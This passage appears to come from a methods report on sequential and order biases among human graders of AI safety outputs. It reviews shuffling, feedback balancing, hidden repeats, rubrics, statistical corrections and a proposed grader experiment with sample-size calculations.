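| Limits on batches, and breaks | Influence of nearby items; fatigue | Other work for batches; indirect evidence for breaks |
| A second, structured look | Memory of a similar example | Other work |
| Training on distinguishing features | Memory of a similar example | Other work |
| Statistical correction | Any effect that the formula includes | Other work |

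### Changing the order of the items

Crowdsourcing projects usually shuffle a batch once and show every worker the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a new shuffle for each worker. They didn't test this, but the variance example in the previous section suggests it would help. When all the raters had just seen the same item, the variance of their average error was at least 1, even with a hundred raters. If each rater has a different previous item, the errors are independent, and the variance with a hundred raters falls to 0.05.

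Shuffling is easy to do in software, but it isn't always the default. The rating tool in *Pearmut* (2026) automatically shuffles the competing models within each document, which deals with position bias. When a project assigns tasks in advance, however, the organiser has to set the order of the documents. Giving each rater a different order may also make raters disagree more, as *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests. A company that judges raters by their agreement could mistake this for carelessness.

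Randomizing the order of cases doesn't correct any single label. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reports that performing one place later raises a figure skater's percentile by 2% on average, so the skater who goes first is at a disadvantage even if the draw is fair. Shuffling also doesn't remove a bias that most orders share. If 90% of a queue is harmless, nearly every rater reaches a borderline item after harmless ones, however often the company shuffles it.

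To keep similar cases apart, the company has to restrict how it shuffles them. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), 12 students and researchers compared chatbot answers that contained advertisements, and the same advertised entity never appeared in two consecutive questions. The published description doesn't include a test of whether this restriction changed anyone's choices.

A gap of one item is probably too short. If each new item removes a tenth of a memory's remaining weight, as in an earlier example, it takes 20 items to remove 88% of its influence. Some effects in the skin studies lasted for weeks. The software must also recognise similar items, which is hard when two texts share a story but few words. In a queue mostly about one topic, there may not be enough other items to put between the similar ones.

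### Keeping the share of harmful items steady

People's idea of harm can widen or narrow when harmful items become rare, so a company might add known harmful items to keep their share constant. If a safer model reduces the share of harmful answers from 30% to 5%, the company would need to add about 36 harmful answers for every 100 new ones to restore the share to 30%, since (5 + 36)/(100 + 36) ≈ 0.30. These could come from older models and also be used as reference items.

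This procedure gives raters more than a third more work, all of it reading harmful text. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a case study of raters who worked closely with researchers, toxic content distressed the raters and reduced the time they were willing to work. Mixing in positive content eased the strain, but it would also make harmful items rarer.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a cheaper variant that changes only the items with feedback. On a medical labelling platform, 290 people looked for cancerous "blast" cells in images of white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they were right. Blasts appeared in 20% of the images with feedback for some people and 50% for others. In the remaining images, the share was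 20% for everyone.

When blasts made up 20% of the images in both streams, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50% of the known images, people missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled stream and raised more false alarms. This change also raised the share of blasts among all the images from 20% to 30%, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the feedback itself.

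More raters would not have been a substitute, because a majority vote strengthens an error that most people make. In an earlier experiment with similar images, in which only 10% of the cells were blasts, people missed 51% of the blasts on average, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more. Models can learn the error too. In the field experiment, image classifiers trained on crowd labels that missed 28% of the blasts missed 24% themselves.

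Balanced feedback suits a company that worries more about missed harm than about false alarms. It could lead graders who already mark safe-cleaning guides as harmful to raise even more false alarms. Epping and colleagues advise companies to measure accuracy on a separate set with the same share of positives as the real work, because accuracy on the balanced set would be misleading.

*AMEL* (2026) tested even mixing on AI judges that grade a series of items in one conversation. Three small models answered yes-or-no questions about 21 items. When the clear "yes" items came first and the clear "no" items last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% by the 14th item. This is weak evidence of drift, because the items changed from "yes" to "no" along the way. When the two kinds alternated, there was no trend, but the answers shifted towards "no" overall, which suggests that an even mix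 can leave a judge too strict throughout.

### Comparing instead of scoring

The main evidence for comparisons from people rating AI answers comes from Chatbot Arena, where "both are bad" verdicts became more common in 2024 while choices between two answers stayed steady. Wang and Pananjady's experiments help explain the difference. They showed online workers circles one at a time and asked them to place each circle's size in one of ten bands, ranked against the whole set. In one experiment, 50 workers finished with the same five large circles. Those who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 9.0 out of 10, while those who had started with large circles gave them 6.8.

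In another experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and the second smallest last. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of these 25 had not scored the two in the right order. They knew which circle was larger, but the way they used the scale had changed between the two scores. The other 25 remembered the comparison wrongly, which is a reason to show both items on the screen together.

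Asking for a rank among recent items, such as "top 10%", doesn't have the same benefit. Wang and Pananjady point out that such scales suit competitions, which aim to pick the best few. They would be a mistake for harm grading, because the most harmful tenth of a safe model's answers may be harmless.

Comparing two answers doesn't show whether either one breaks the policy. A company could instead compare each new answer with a few fixed answers near the boundary, so that "worse than this one" means "harmful". With three fixed answers, 100 new ones would need 300 comparisons, whereas comparing all 100 with each other would take 4,950. Using fixed answers should reduce how much recent cases shift the rater's standard, though a recent case that resembles the new answer could still bias the choice.

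### Checking whether the standard has moved

Reference items reveal drift when raters begin to label an unchanged item differently. A hidden repeat is an item that the same rater judges twice without being told. Wang and Pananjady describe a similar method used for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. Its organisers occasionally give graders calibration essays and tell them when their marks deviate. Wang and Pananjady consider this effective because full-time graders see many essays and the quality changes slowly. A safety queue, however, can change overnight when a new model arrives. Statistical tests can also detect drift in the marking of essays, music and clinical skills, but they do not correct it.

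*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) reports an annotation study in which two of the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences from research papers according to whether the phrase "rather than" annoyed them. Each researcher labelled the sentences in two batches on different days, in their own random order. As a check, 40 early items in each batch appeared again later under new identifiers.

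| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the same label both times | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Repeats that changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats that changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| "Annoying" share of 2026 sentences, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| "Annoying" share of 2026 sentences, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

Annotator 2 used "annoying" almost twice as often in the second batch as in the first. The repeats could not reveal this jump because each item was repeated within the same batch, and the annotator's rate was flat within each batch. Both annotators look stable on the repeats alone because most of the changed labels moved between "legitimate" and "unsure", and changes to and from "annoying" nearly cancelled out.

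The jump, from about 14 of 250 sentences in the first batch to 40 of 400 in the second, may be partly due to chance. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The annotators also labelled the second batch after analysing the first, which may have changed what they noticed. If Zamaraeva and colleagues had repeated some first-batch sentences in the second batch, they could have distinguished changes in the annotators from differences between the sentences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions for this kind of check, and testing the consistency of ratings before training on them.

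Eighty repeats are also too few to detect a small drift. Annotator 1 changed seven labels to or from "annoying". If each change was equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard error of √7/80, or 3.3 percentage points, so the repeats can't rule out a drift of five points in either direction. Borderline items make better repeats than obvious ones, whose labels rarely change. A company should replace the repeated items before raters start to recognise them.

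Once reference items show that ratings have shifted, the company can adjust the scores, as Chen and colleagues did with other models' votes on Chatbot Arena. This adjustment does not correct errors caused by look-alike cases.

### Batches, breaks and a second look

The evidence on batch make-up that is closest to safety grading comes from LinkedIn. In *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning* (Zhuang and Young, 2015), crowdworkers marked comments as acceptable or inappropriate, with spam and profanity counted as inappropriate. They saw up to five comments on the same post together. In one example, workers marked a comment with a video link acceptable in a batch where every comment had the link, but inappropriate in a batch where no other comment had one.

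Zhuang and Young then put the same comments in different batches. Workers were less likely to catch an inappropriate comment when the batch contained at least one other inappropriate comment. They were more likely to flag an acceptable comment by mistake when it appeared with at least two or three inappropriate ones. But workers wrongly flagged acceptable comments less often when they saw them in a batch than when they saw them alone, so other comments can also help. A company that needs to show several items together should at least vary which items appear together for different raters.

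Breaks should work best against influences that fade quickly. For instance, a rest might slow the hourly rise in scores at Bing if fatigue was the cause, but a lunch break is unlikely to make a rater forget a striking case.

Short sessions have a disadvantage too, because raters seem to need time to get used to a scale. If a company discards the first five labels of every session as practice, it loses 10% of a 50-item session but 25% of a 20-item one.

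A second look can help a grader correct a first impression. In the medical experiments, structured reflection improved diagnoses, though some of the gain probably came from having another try. A grader could record a label, list the features of the text for and against it, then do the same for the opposite label before deciding. A position paper in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) calls for using psychological methods of this kind in crowdsourced labelling and testing which ones work.

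Taking a second look at every item would add a lot of time. Suppose a first look takes 25 seconds and a second one 75, and software requests a second look only for the 10% of items that most resemble a recent one. The average time per item then rises by 30%, from 25 to 32.5 seconds. The method fails if the rater doesn't know which features matter. An immediate second look also leaves the misleading case fresh in the rater's mind, so bringing the item back the next day might work better. Letting raters revise old scores whenever they like is harder on them because, as Wang and Pananjady note, they have to remember earlier items to compare them with later ones.

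### Teaching the features that separate look-alikes

Medical residents in Brazil who had practised telling similar diseases apart were hardly affected by a recent misleading case, although the evidence that the training helped is weaker than the published test suggests. People who rate harmful content often train on examples too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), annotators first practised on 30 hand-picked comments and saw the correct label and further examples after each answer. The study didn't compare this training with another method.

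Training on examples doesn't necessarily teach people what separates two similar cases. A rubric can do so directly. This invented one covers the two texts from the start of the report:

| Feature | Answer about making the gas | Guide to safe cleaning | Use in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the two products | Yes | Yes | Ignore |
| Mentions that they form a poisonous gas | Yes | Yes | Ignore |
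| Encourages the reader to combine them | Yes | No, says to keep them apart | Harmful if yes |
| Explains how to produce more gas or expose someone to it | Yes | No | Harmful if yes |
| Includes a safety warning | No | Yes | Not enough by itself |

If every harmless practice text had a warning and no harmful one did, graders could learn to look for warnings and ignore everything else. The practice set should therefore include a harmful text disguised as a safety notice and a harmless news report that describes an accident without giving advice. Graders should also see the texts in different orders, or they may learn to assume that the second of two similar texts is harmless.

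Finding the pairs and writing a rubric for each takes the most work. A company could search its audited labels for texts with similar wording but opposite correct labels. Graders could still be misled by kinds of look-alikes that the training left out.

Discussion between raters is another way to teach distinctions. *Annotator in the Loop* combined group training with weekly meetings about examples, and its raters agreed with each other more than crowdworkers who had labelled a similar dataset from a template. The projects differed in several ways, so the meetings may not have caused the higher agreement. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate. Discussing a vivid example at a meeting gives every rater the same recent case, which could lead them all to make the same mistake afterwards.

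### Correcting the labels afterwards

If a company has logged the order, it can estimate the effect of the previous item and subtract it. For numerical scores, the simplest correction is:

corrected score(t) = score(t) − b1 × (score(t − 1) − average score)

Here b1 is the effect of the previous score from the regression described earlier. If b1 = 0.1, the average is 50 and the last item got 80, a recorded 53 becomes 53 − 0.1 × 30 = 50. Subtraction doesn't work for a choice between two answers, but the company can add a term for the previous choice to the formula that trains the reward model:

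log-odds(A) = rA − rB + b × previous

"Previous" is 1 if the rater's last choice was on the same side of the screen as A, and −1 if it was on the other side. Training fits b together with the scores, and the company then uses only the scores. Ferrara and colleagues used a similar term to correct the bias towards certain names.

The correction is too large when b1 measures something other than influence. If half the items in a queue are harmful and 70% of items match the one before, even perfect labels would give b1 = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in a regression that left out the correct labels. Subtracting 0.4 times the previous label would then distort accurate data. The averaging error in short batches, described earlier, can also make b1 negative when nobody is influenced, and correcting for it would pull labels towards the previous ones. The correction can also be too small, because opposite effects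 may cancel out and leave b1 near zero. In that case, the regression needs a separate term for similarity between the two items.

Wang and Pananjady tested a different correction, which assumes that raters rank each item among those seen so far. If item t ranks r-th from the bottom, its expected score is:

score(t) = r / (t + 1)

In the experiment where the second-smallest circle came last, the expected scores are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 2/6. The raw scores rank the last circle below the first, even though the last is larger. Under the correction, 2/6 means "second from the bottom of five", so the last circle is placed just above the first, which gives the right order.

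This worked better than the raw scores for that unbalanced sequence. But when 240 workers saw five circles in all 120 possible orders, the raw scores were already good on average and the correction made them worse. It assumed that workers arrived with no idea of how large a circle might be, so it treated genuine knowledge as bias. Wang and Pananjady therefore let the formula count n0 imaginary earlier items:

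score(t) = r / (n0 + t + 1)

A larger n0 represents a more experienced rater and produces a smaller correction. In the experiment with ten circles, setting n0 to 5 or 10 gave more accurate scores than the raw ones, while setting it to 0 reversed the direction of the errors. A grader who has labeled thousands of cases might need almost no correction. Wang and Pananjady suggest using the corrected scores to find cases to review, without automatically replacing the original scores.

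Known-answer items can also help correct a whole batch. *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* (Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2015) models a worker who sometimes judges each item separately and sometimes ranks the batch and marks only the top few. Suppose a batch of five contains three bad comments, and the worker catches all three when judging separately but 30% of the time ranks the batch and marks only the worst one. On average, the worker then catches 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 80% of the bad comments. The method estimates these habits from known-answer items and then infers the likely correct labels. Zhuang and colleagues report that it was effective on simulated and real data, but it may not capture every effect. In the model, bad comments take the top places in the ranking, so acceptable comments in the same batch are less likely to be marked as bad by mistake. Zhuang and Young found the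 opposite, with more of these mistakes when the neighbouring comments were bad.

Epping and colleagues corrected for a general reluctance to report rare cells. Half of their participants gave a probability that each image showed a blast, which the researchers adjusted with:

log-odds(corrected) = α × log-odds(reported) + β

The researchers chose the formula's parameters, α and β, to fit the images with known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1, a reported 35% becomes 59%, which turns a miss into a detection at a 50% cutoff. But when they fitted the formula to each person separately, the miss rate rose to about 60%. This was partly because someone who completed the minimum of 200 images had seen only about 13 known blasts in the 20% condition, too few for a reliable fit. Even a reliable fit would not always prevent misses, because a person who can't tell the cells apart should report 20% for every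 image, which is well calibrated but misses every blast at that cutoff.

Averaging nine people's adjusted answers and then correcting the averages in the same way gave a miss rate of about 9% and a false alarm rate of about 3%. Epping and colleagues didn't report results for the pooled correction alone, so it is unclear whether a company needs both corrections. Neither correction uses the order of the images, so neither would fix an error caused by a particular look-alike.

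### An experiment with safety graders

Existing rating logs can give a first indication of whether a recently seen case affects ratings of similar ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked whether their two annotators were more likely to call a sentence annoying if it was among the five that followed an especially blatant use of "rather than". Neither was. One annotator called 9% of those sentences annoying, against 11% of the others, and the other annotator 5% against 9%. However, the check covered only six blatant uses, too few to settle the question, and the sentences that followed did not have to resemble them.

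A direct experiment would use harmless target texts, such as the guide to safe cleaning, and randomly choose what the grader reads just before each one. It could be a harmful look-alike, an equally harmful text on another subject, or a neutral text. The outcome is how often graders wrongly mark the target harmful. The mechanisms predict different changes compared with the neutral text:

| Mechanism | After a harmful look-alike | After an unrelated harmful text |
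|---|---|---|
| Exemplar retrieval | More false "harmful" labels | Little change |
| Anchoring on the last score | More | More |
| Moving reference | Fewer | Fewer |
| Gambler's fallacy | Fewer | Fewer |

The comparison between the two harmful texts matters most. Both are equally severe and should receive the same label, so a higher error rate after the look-alike would suggest that the resemblance caused the extra errors. Comparing the unrelated harmful text with the neutral one would show the effect of seeing harmful text in general.

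Suppose graders wrongly mark 20% of targets harmful in one group and 23% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77] / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 judgments

A common shortcut, 16 × p × (1 − p)/difference², gives about 2,850 judgments per group for a difference of three points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take only about 290 per group, so a small pilot could detect a bias as large as some of those in medicine.

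These figures assume independent judgments. If each grader judged 60 targets in only one condition, and judgments by the same grader had a correlation of 0.05, each group would need 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95 times as many judgments, or about 11,600. Rotating all graders through all three conditions avoids most of this increase, because a strict grader is then strict in every condition. For example, 147 graders could each judge 60 targets, 20 in each condition. Each condition would then have 2,940 judgments, 49 for each target. Variation in the effect across graders and targets would still require a somewhat larger sample.

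The graders should also see unrelated texts between the pairs, to hide the design and to let the influence of one pair fade before the next. Some of the extra pairs should consist of two similar harmful texts, so that graders don't learn to assume that a text resembling the harmful one before it is harmless. With two unrelated texts after each pair, a grader would read 240 texts. At the pace of *PluriHarms*, this would take nearly two hours and would be best split into two sessions.

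Testing a remedy in the same way takes far more data. Suppose a look-alike raises errors from 20% to 23%, and training on a rubric halves that increase. Detecting the improvement would take about 23,000 judgments in each of four groups: trained and untrained graders, each with and without the look-alike. If the look-alike instead raised errors by 10 points, about 2,250 judgments per group would be enough to detect a halving. It would therefore make sense for a company to find the look-alikes that mislead its graders most and test remedies on those first.
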